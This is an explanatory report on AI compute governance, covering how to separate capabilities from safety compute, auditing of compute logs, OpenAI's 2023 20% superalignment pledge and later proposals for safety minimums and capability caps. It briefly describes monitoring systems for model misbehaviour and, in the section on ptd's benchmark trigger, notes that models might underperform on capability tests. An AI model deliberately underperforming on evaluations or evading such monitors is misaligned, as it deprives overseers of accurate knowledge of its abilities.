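Larsen and Dean classify work by its effects, so any work that benefits capabilities counts as capabilities research. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference to support these activities.

Larsen and Dean describe the exempt category as research with "minimal" effects on capabilities, which leaves room for small benefits. A rule that allowed no benefit at all would exempt almost nothing, because most research teaches a company something it could use to improve its models. Larsen and Dean say the category is hard to define precisely, but that the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capabilities gains from its exempt compute.

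The two proposals would probably classify most of the hard cases the same way. Human feedback and the supervision of stronger models would usually count as capabilities research under both. Westover and Sheffield want a classification that experts can agree on even if they disagree about a project's benefits. Larsen and Dean's rule requires an auditor to judge those benefits, which makes disputes more likely but also allows the rule to cover new kinds of research that nobody thought to list.

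Larsen and Dean's rule also covers some compute outside research. If a company trains its models on customers' conversations, the compute that produced those conversations counts as capabilities compute, even though it also served customers. In their example, this raises capabilities compute from 64% to 66% of the company's total. Without this provision, a company could cut its research compute while generating training data by serving customers.

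Both definitions treat a project with a moderate capabilities benefit much like one with a large benefit. AI Futures Project describes an alternative for safety earmarks, in which auditors would confirm that the work was safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using its capabilities insights in its frontier models. The regulator could adjust the required amount of safety compute based on that estimate. This would leave more room for dual-use work, but auditors would have to value insights that the company hadn't used yet.

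The group would prefer to avoid most of the classification by requiring companies to publish the work they do with reserved safety compute. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

Having to publish could also make safety research less useful, because a team might avoid testing a safety method on the company's real training code if it then had to reveal the code. If Tan is right about the store of unpublished results, this would affect work that companies already do. AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, but have auditors ensure that any progress on capabilities became public. The auditors would still have to judge which details help capabilities, though in fewer cases.

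### Monitoring and research

A company also spends compute on monitoring models for misuse or misbehaviour while they work. Monitoring reduces harm, so it is safety compute in a broad sense. But it isn't safety research, because running a monitor doesn't produce new knowledge about how to make AI safe.

Safety work can use enough compute for this distinction to matter. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work after the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for this. The figure is not a share of all OpenAI's compute, and it is unrelated to the 20% that the company pledged to its superalignment team in 2023.

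Suppose the imaginary company monitored the 21 units of internal inference in its capabilities research at the same overhead. This would take 4.2 units, almost as much as its 5-unit safety research programme. If monitoring counted as safety research, the company could report 9.2 units without running any new alignment experiments. If it counted as capabilities research, the company could make room under its cap by monitoring less. Putting monitoring in a separate category avoids both problems.

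OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* puts expanding monitoring and advancing alignment research under separate headings. Larsen and Dean also count monitors that check for misuse separately when they break down a company's compute use. In their illustration, these monitors' share of compute rises from 4% to 11% when the company slows capabilities research. AI Futures Project separates the two less clearly, listing better monitoring as one of the ways that safety research agendas can use large amounts of compute. A broader definition of safety compute makes it easier for a company to meet a promise without new research, which is one reason it matters that OpenAI later interpreted its pledge as covering safety efforts across the whole company.

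Improving a monitor is research, unlike running it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes automated layers of internal monitoring that begin with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An auditor could count the compute for those tests as safety research and count the compute for running the monitors each day separately.

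Some monitoring runs inside the same job that serves the customer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few more words of output. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separate classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

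A compute log might record these assessments as part of serving customers. If a company used them to replace some of its separate monitors, its reported safety compute would fall even if it caught just as much misuse. A rule requiring a minimum number of chip-hours for monitoring would then discourage companies from saving compute this way. Regulators would do better to set requirements for what monitors detect, and use the compute figures only to distinguish monitoring from research.

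### How companies would report their compute

A definition constrains a company only if someone can check how the company applied it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI research require such checks, even those that don't mention compute. To enforce a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally, for example, auditors need to know about all the company's internal jobs so they can confirm that none uses the model early.

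Larsen and Dean propose a process that starts with a log of every job on the company's chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also records the code, the datasets and any other jobs or agents the job started. For inference, it records the model and the amount of text, and keeps a transcript unless it has promised the customer not to retain data. An entry for a monitor identifies the jobs it watches.

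The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. The company reports idle chips separately, including spares and new racks that aren't running yet. In Larsen and Dean's example, idle chips make up 7% of compute, a larger share than non-capabilities research has before the slowdown.

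Next, the company publishes its totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, lists discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimates the error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be chosen.

Even a small sample can help expose disguised capabilities projects. If these projects took 10% of the exempt compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time. If they took 2%, a single report would include one about 45% of the time, but a year of independent samples would almost certainly include one. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description. Researchers at rival companies may be best at this, since they know the field and have a reason to complain.

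Lifland considers the public part less essential than the verification. An outside auditor has to establish that the company used its known compute as it claims and has no hidden compute. AI Futures Project suggests giving auditors the same kind of access as a privileged employee. A log alone wouldn't be enough for the auditors, because it wouldn't show chips that the company left out.

Larsen and Dean also want companies to face penalties for false reports. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that the California law SB 53 requires of large AI developers. Later, the figures could move into financial disclosures or come under a dedicated regulation. Executives liable for the figures would have a reason to look for errors before the auditor did.

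### Misreporting and the 6% error estimate

Larsen and Dean say their basic process isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around a cap. Executives might lie, or employees might hide work from them. A company might also obtain research from compute that its records don't cover. Teams can also gradually describe and shape their projects to fit the exempt category, without deliberately deceiving anyone. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies state explicitly in each report that they haven't used the most worrying loopholes.

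Larsen and Dean estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. No company has yet run this process under a binding cap. Larsen and Dean also say they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities research could use as much as 21%. Under the square-root rule, its capabilities research would then be about 18% faster than the regulator intended. This would weaken the cap, but the research would still be much slower than with the 64% share in Larsen and Dean's example.

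The same error would matter much more for a safety earmark, because safety research gets a far smaller share of compute. Auditors whose estimates could be off by six percentage points might be able to confirm that a company had slowed its capabilities research, but they couldn't reliably tell whether it had met a 5% minimum for safety research or done almost none.

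## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, but it didn't name an auditor, a schedule or a unit of measurement. Leike and Sutskever's superalignment team would lead the work. Ten months later, both of them had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. According to people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to 20%, but OpenAI says it kept its promise. Both claims could be true, because the pledge could be read in several ways. By the end of 2025, the most demanding reading would have required 170 times as much compute as the least demanding.

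### Why the team wanted compute

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that the team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. To trust such a researcher, the team first needed a way to train it on tasks too difficult for people to judge unaided, as well as automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. The team also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods would detect them.

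In the AXRP interview, Leike explained why the plan depended more on chips than on hiring. The team had about 20 people in July 2023 and was unlikely to pass 100 within its four years. Leike expected the growth in its output to come from AI systems, which would need compute to run. If these systems did 99% of the tasks in alignment research, people would do only one task in a hundred, and the same team could produce about 100 times as much research. At 99.9%, it could produce 1,000 times as much.

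The team also had uses for compute before it could build the automated researcher. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that spending more compute on AI assistants could help people evaluate a model's work better. Automated interpretability was another use, since a method that needs no human attention can cover all of a very large model if there are enough chips. But Leike also said that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. He said on the AXRP podcast that the team might need much less compute than OpenAI had promised, or much more.

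Leike wanted a share large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so large that people would doubt whether the company could still train frontier models. The 20% was therefore not an estimate of what the research required. He thought it might exceed all other investments in alignment combined.

### What the wording left open

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, which according to Leike included chips on order as well as chips in use. This limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post's 2023 headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, and Wiblin introduced the interview with Leike in similar terms. When asked on AXRP whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it acquired more chips, Leike said it would depend on how things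 went.

Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

The table shows what each reading would have required at the end of 2025. It uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The end-of-2023 figure stands in for the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

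| Reading of the pledge | H100 equivalents required at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 340,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock in each of four years | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock in each of four years | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2,000 | 0.1% |

The 5% schedule and the back-loaded one both total 20,000 H100s running for one year, spread over four years. OpenAI could have supplied that amount in just over four days if it had used all its end-of-2025 chips for alignment. The four years end in July 2027, so on the back-loaded reading OpenAI could provide almost nothing for three years and still keep its promise.

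The pledge was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its main research bet, but expected many other teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. For example, his team might develop a method and hand it to engineers who were better at scaling, and those engineers might then use much of the compute.

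The announcement most naturally means that any team could use the compute, but only for research on aligning systems much more capable than people. OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias.

### How growth shrank the promised share

If a company reserves a fixed amount of compute and its total compute grows by a factor of g each year, the reserved share after t years is the original share divided by g^t. A 20% share of a total that triples every year falls to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

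OpenAI's own figures are close to this. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives the power capacity of the company's compute in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Computing power grew faster than electrical power, about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. The next table shows how a reserve of 20% of the end-of-2023 stock would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total compute on each measure.

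| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Reserve as a share of power | Reserve as a share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 5% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5–6 GW | 0.7–0.8% | 0.3% |

The last row uses outside forecasts of OpenAI's capacity that Epoch AI cites, which would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power.

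The choice of unit matters more as chips improve. A company that promised 20% of its chips, or of its electricity, could give its safety researchers the oldest hardware and keep the promise with far less than 20% of its computing power. OpenAI never specified whether its pledge referred to chips, electricity or computing power.

These percentages may be too low, because OpenAI could have ordered a lot of compute by July 2023 that it hadn't yet installed. If its orders covered everything it was using at the end of 2024, the reserve would have been 0.12 GW, or about 6% of its capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI appears never to have published the compute total it used to calculate the 20%, so outsiders can't choose between these figures.

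Leike thought shares of this kind were the wrong measure. When one of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment, Leike replied that people should compare the pledge with other investments in alignment. He said it was far more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had spent before.

By that standard, the pledge was very large. With 20,000 H100s, a team could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a month. That is also about 40% of the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety compute in July 2026, when Anthropic was a far bigger company than OpenAI had been in 2023. A fixed reserve would have remained useful for years for research on small models, since the same experiment doesn't take more compute as the company grows.

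The listener's comparison matters more for methods that researchers have to test on production models, because those models grow with the company's compute. It also matters if safety research has to keep pace with capabilities research. Safety research will not keep pace on a reserve that falls from 20% to 1.2% of the total in two years unless safety researchers become much more efficient over that time.

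Reserving 20% of its compute as the total grew would have cost OpenAI much more than the 2023 reserve. Friar reports that the company's revenue rose in step with its compute, from an annual rate of $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, or roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the 2023 reserve was worth about $400 million a year in revenue, and 20% of all compute at the end of 2025 would have been worth about $4 billion. These are averages over all of OpenAI's compute, including what it used for research, so the revenue from a few extra chips could have been higher or lower. But Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and believes more of it would have brought in customers faster, so managers had a strong reason to prefer the narrower readings of the pledge.

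### What the team received

OpenAI's leaders set compute budgets every quarter. According to Kahn's six sources, the superalignment team's budget was always far below 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budgets, but the sources said leadership routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

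The sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OODA Loop reports a similar account from a team member, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. Leike, however, complained publicly. After resigning, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

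According to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's compute. If this is a share of OpenAI's total in spring 2024, which was already larger than at the end of 2023, the team was getting less than 4% of the end-of-2023 stock, short of even the 5% schedule. Only the back-loaded schedule allows so little in the first year, and nobody seems to have told the team to expect it.

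Leike had said in 2023 that the team still needed to work out how to use the compute wisely, so low use in the first few months would not have been surprising. But that doesn't explain why the leadership refused requests from a team so far below its promised share. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the problem on which Wen and colleagues later tested automated researchers.

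Five of the sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days. Sutskever remained an employee but never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be right, and in either case the team's compute depended heavily on its leaders' influence.

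OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved them into its wider research organisation so that they would not work in isolation.

This has some merit. Leike had told AXRP that one reason to do alignment research at OpenAI was the chance to work closely with other teams and learn whether a method was useful. But once the researchers were spread across the company, no group remained that could compare its own budget with the pledge and complain about the difference. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) also cites a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as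 able as people, had left by August 2024. A smaller staff would have requested less compute, so the company would have had fewer requests to refuse.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism by thanking him and describing a different approach to safety. According to Kahn, OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This may have been a reasonable research strategy, but OpenAI had pledged the compute for work on future models.

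The team's experience gives some support to the argument that companies will cut safety research when compute is short, an argument that otherwise rests on reasoning about incentives. OpenAI's leadership refused the team's requests even though the company was under no compute cap and had made a public promise, which should have made refusing harder. However, Kahn's sources did not say how often the leadership refused flex requests from capabilities teams, which weakens the evidence. If every team was short of chips, the refusals show only that the pledge gave safety research no priority.

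### How OpenAI later described the pledge

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

The senators' paraphrase was broader than OpenAI's pledge. They didn't mention that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, and they wrote "AI safety" where OpenAI had promised compute for superintelligence alignment. The broader wording made it easier for OpenAI to answer yes.

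Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the reply. NDTV reports that the company said it would continue to uphold its promise of compute for safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI again limited the pledge to compute it had already secured, but described the purpose as AI safety in general. It added that the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. The reply did not give the percentage the senators had asked for.

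Altman left out the limit when he described the commitment in public. In an August 1 post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, he said the company was committed to giving safety work throughout the company "at least 20% of the computing resources". Most readers would take this to mean a fifth of all of OpenAI's compute. If the letter described the commitment correctly, the company had promised much less, and the difference was growing every month.

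Critics accused OpenAI of changing what the pledge meant. They had understood it as compute for superalignment, and pointed out that OpenAI had announced the team and the 20% together. OpenAI has a good answer to part of this, since Leike said publicly in 2023, long before any dispute, that the compute was not necessarily for his team. At least one critic later accepted that the pledge was for the problem rather than for the team specifically, but still argued that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the pledge by denying the team compute.

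OpenAI has no such answer about what the compute is for. Leike told AXRP in 2023 that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were already working on making the company's current models behave well. If their work counts as a safety effort, OpenAI could meet much of its commitment with compute it would have used anyway to improve ChatGPT. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI also replaced "four years" with a multi-year period, which has no end date.

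The broader commitment could be easy to meet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's 2026 monitoring system has a 20% overhead. If OpenAI monitored work that took up 6% of its compute, the monitors would use about 1.2%, the same share that a fifth of its 2023 stock made up at the end of 2025. OpenAI could then meet the commitment without any research on superintelligence.

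The superalignment team came up again at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever testified the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". Rosie Campbell, a former member of the company's AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without the kind of work these teams did, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Campbell said the superalignment team ended in late 2024, although Fortune had reported its end in May of that year.

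Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products takes a lot of compute, but said that compute was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike's plan, however, relied on automated researchers that would have needed enormous amounts of it. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The testimony helps explain why former staff cared about the team, but doesn't establish how much compute OpenAI owed the team.

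### Writing a pledge that can be checked

OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity by promising that, in every quarter until July 2027, research on aligning systems more capable than people would get at least 20% of the company's compute, measured in H100-equivalent hours. This wording would have specified the base, schedule, unit and purpose. Safety work on current products and the routine running of monitors would not have counted toward the 20%. If OpenAI had also published the share every quarter, the first report would have appeared in the autumn of 2023, and outsiders would have learned about any shortfall months before Leike resigned.

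A fixed quarterly minimum would have been a problem in 2023 because the team wasn't ready to use so much compute. To meet the minimum, OpenAI might have run unneeded experiments or left chips idle. It could instead have promised to approve every request for this research until the research reached 20% of the company's compute. The head of the team would decide which requests to submit, so individual researchers couldn't waste the allowance. A single refusal below the 20% limit would break the promise, and Kahn's sources describe many. The team could have proved a breach with two records, the refused request and the total for the quarter.

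But a company could keep a promise to approve requests by not hiring alignment researchers, or by dissolving their team, so that nobody makes any. The pledge would therefore also need a low minimum, perhaps 5%, and a rule about who takes over the right to request compute if the team closes. It would also help if that person could complain to someone outside management, such as the board or an auditor, without risking their shares in the company. Staff who left OpenAI in 2024 had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and would change it.

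A larger promised share is also easier to audit. Even if audits can be off by six percentage points, as Larsen and Dean's estimate may imply, an auditor could easily tell a 20% share from the 1–2% that the team reportedly received. A reserve fixed at 20% of the 2023 stock would have fallen to about 6% of total compute by the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 it would have been 1.2%, too small for the auditor to tell whether it existed.

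A company that wants to promise a fixed amount could avoid this problem by reserving a particular cluster of chips for alignment research. The auditor would only have to check which jobs ran on that cluster, however large the rest of the company became. But within a few years the cluster might be too slow to test anything on the company's newest models.

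## Proposals to reserve compute for safety research

OpenAI chose its own 20% share and later decided what that share covered. Since then, other researchers have proposed shares and caps for the whole industry. Their numbers are hard to compare directly because a quarter of a company's compute, a third of its research budget and a 15% cap on capabilities research are shares of different things. The proposals would also apply to different organisations and start at different times. None of them bases its number on an estimate of how much compute safety research needs.

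### A third of research budgets

Three months after OpenAI's pledge, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

The call sets a target for spending but no minimum for compute. A public funder could meet the target with grants for salaries alone. A frontier company would find that harder. If chips took 70% of its research budget, less than a third would remain for everything else, so some of the compute would have to go to safety research. But the company could still meet the target by hiring many safety researchers and leaving them short of chips.

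Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what these organisations spend on capabilities. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, which supports spending more but doesn't explain why the share should be a third. They also write that nobody can solve the open safety problems by "simply using more computing power to train bigger models". Here they warn against expecting safety to improve automatically as models grow. Safety researchers may still need many chips for their own experiments.

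The money could go to many kinds of work, including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks. A company could therefore meet the one-third target while doing little alignment research. The proposal was meant to take effect immediately and had no legal force. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues recommend rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability levels, and some later proposals apply that idea to compute.

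### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The percentages are examples, and the government would adjust them after measuring the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones.

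The 25% is a share of all compute, so it is a much larger demand than a third of research spending. Research would have only 30% of the company's compute, and safety would get five-sixths of that. The customer minimum alone could slow capabilities research. The AI Futures Project recommends both minimums to balance feasibility and safety.

The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would work out the publication rules during this initial period and raise the minimum to 25% once the reserved compute was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress.

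The group is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile by the time AI reaches a milestone the group calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In August, members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to impose aggressive limits immediately, but all supported starting with moderate ones. Of the possible trials, they expected a safety minimum of 5–20% to have the greatest direct benefits.

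A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause on capabilities research. The company could not train or test new models and would have to idle any chips its customers didn't need. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that a government could impose with almost no preparation. Companies could weaken it by generating training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

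Such a pause would also stop safety research on the company's own chips, although outside researchers could still study its finished models as customers. The group would prefer to combine the pause with a safety minimum if regulators could tell safety work from capabilities work. Governments may act before regulators can do this. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to slow AI development soon, and lists giving all compute to outside customers among the blunt measures they may choose if nobody has prepared a better one.

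A company could try to meet the 25% minimum by relabelling capabilities research as safety research. The customer minimum limits how much it could gain. If the company disguised its entire safety share, capabilities research would get 30% of its compute, which is six times the intended 5% but less than half of the imaginary company's original 70%. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on compulsory publication to discourage relabelling. It also assumes that honest safety research will help capabilities. In its modelling, the 25% for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute for capabilities research would, which doubles the effective share to 10%.

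Even an honest company might struggle to use so much compute well. If safety research had about 4% of Anthropic's compute in July, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, a 25% minimum would increase that share about sixfold. A quarter of the company's estimated compute at the end of 2025 is about 300,000 H100s. A safety team that already produced more results than it could check would gain little from the extra compute.

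Experiments on full-scale models could use the extra chips. With 300,000 H100s, a company could train two models with 25 times GPT-4's compute, one with a safety change and one without, in a little over three months. With 48,000, the same comparison would take about 20 months. But strict publication rules could discourage such experiments, because they use the company's newest training code, so the exceptions that auditors allow are very important.

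The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to gain time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the alignment research. It therefore prefers, in principle, a limit on risk, such as a 1% monthly chance of existential catastrophe per company, as estimated by independent assessors. A company would then have a reason to spend compute on anything that lowered its current risk. The group concedes that this might not encourage alignment research with longer-term benefits, so a compute earmark could still be useful alongside a risk limit.

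### A cap on capabilities research

Larsen and Dean's plan of November 2026 limits the compute companies can use for capabilities research and lets them choose how to use the rest, without reserving any for safety. The first part of the plan is verified disclosure of how companies allocate their compute. Companies could start disclosing this voluntarily, so that rivals could believe a company that said it was slowing down. A government could later make the cap compulsory.

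In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities compute, including customer compute that produces training data, from 66% of its total to 20%. The rest of customers' compute rises from 19% to 51%, monitoring for misuse and non-capabilities research each rise from 4% to 11%, and idle chips stay at 7%. Each share that rises becomes about 2.7 times as large, as would happen if the company divided the freed compute among these uses in proportion to their previous shares. With the same method, a 15% cap on capabilities compute would raise non-capabilities research to about 12%.

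The cap doesn't require any of this increase. A company could sell all the freed compute to customers and leave non-capabilities research at 4%. But the cap does reduce what the company gives up by doing safety research. Without a cap, each hour of chip time that managers give to safety researchers is an hour lost to capabilities research, which sets the company back in a race. Once capabilities research has reached its limit, it couldn't use the extra hour anyway, so safety research competes for compute mainly with paying customers. A cap on all research has the opposite effect, because safety and capabilities research then compete for a smaller total.

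Two other effects could help safety research. A company that nearly tripled the compute it offered customers would probably have to lower its prices to sell it all, so it would give up less revenue by keeping some for safety. Its capabilities researchers would also have too few chips for their experiments, so the company could move some of these researchers to safety teams. Neither effect would matter much if customer demand were strong enough for the company to sell all the compute at the old price.

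Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a delay of a year, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. Lowering capabilities research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute cuts the amount it gets by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, capabilities research returns to its original amount of compute in about 13 months. If progress depends on all the research compute used so far, the cap delays distant milestones by up to 13 months and nearer ones by less.

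This calculation leaves out the work of AI researchers and any gains from using scarce chips more carefully. It also depends on how fast compute grows. If the company's compute only doubled each year, the same cap would cause a delay of up to about two years.

Larsen and Dean think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to establish a more lasting regime, such as an international agreement.

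A waiting period is an alternative to the cap. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose idea inspired the AI Futures Project's published safety minimum, argued in November for restricting companies' internal use of new models instead of reallocating compute. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, reply that caps are about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more long-term benefits. But they think the difference is small enough that advocates should support whichever is clearly more feasible. Unlike a cap, a waiting period doesn't free any chips, so a company that wants to expand its safety compute still has to take it from another use.

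Leicht thinks that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also "fairly easy to game". He would combine them, in sequence, with safety standards that companies must meet before going further and limits on the speed of progress itself.

### A quarter of compute at a set capability score

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum writer ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit to using 25% of their compute for safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The share would then rise as models improved. Governments could put pressure on companies that didn't volunteer.

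The post gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. It cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would score 210. ptd admits that asking for only 25% just before that point looks weak compared with the other compute proposals, but thinks that companies might agree to it and that it would set a useful precedent.

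Both numbers come from comparisons with nuclear power. To choose the score, ptd compares the $700 billion in damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the $3–6 billion from arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The post assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Starting from $4.5 billion, the middle of the range for the hack, damage reaches Chernobyl's level after about 7.3 doublings. This gives a score of 205, which is 36 points above GPT-6 Astra.

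ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the trigger is very sensitive to it. If danger doubled every 3 points, the score would be 191. If it doubled every 10, the score would be 242, and the commitment would take effect long after AI had overtaken top experts. Companies might also make their models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project, which would use a similar index to adjust its minimums, suggests including private benchmarks and giving models extra training on the tested tasks to reveal hidden abilities.

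The 25% figure is the midpoint of 20–30%, which ptd gives as the lower end of safety's share of a nuclear plant's capital costs. This is weak support for reserving a share of research compute, because a plant's safety spending goes mostly to equipment that protects that plant, such as cooling and containment systems. The closest equivalent at an AI company is the compute that runs monitors and other safeguards. If the comparison were taken literally, a company could reach 25% with monitoring and do no additional alignment research.

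Nuclear regulators usually set safety requirements and let the cost of meeting them determine the share spent on safety, rather than telling the builder to spend a fixed percentage. A plant that spent 25% of its budget on safety but had no reliable way to cool the reactor would not get a licence. The comparison with nuclear power therefore supports safety standards better than a fixed share. Nobody yet knows how to write such standards for aligning highly capable AI. That is a reason to fund the research, but nuclear costs can't show how much it needs.

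Timing is also a problem. A nuclear plant's owner pays for safety systems before the plant starts running, but under ptd's proposal, companies would have to reach the full 25% only when AI could already cause damage on Chernobyl's scale. Research that begins then may take years to produce a usable method. Committing a smaller share earlier would follow the nuclear example more closely. ptd's practical case for a modest, concrete promise is more convincing and doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison.

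### The four proposals at one company

The table applies each proposal to the imaginary company, which originally used 70 units of compute for capabilities research, 5 for safety research and 25 for customers. The figures for Bengio and colleagues' proposal assume that the research budget is spent entirely on compute and stays at 75 units.

| Proposal | Share | Who is bound | When it starts | Least for safety research | Most for capabilities research |
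|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | A third of research budgets for safety | Companies and public funders, voluntarily | At once | 25 | 50 |
| AI Futures Project | 25% of all compute for safety and 70% for customers | US frontier companies, by law | By Automated Coder at the latest, with trials earlier | 25 | 5 |
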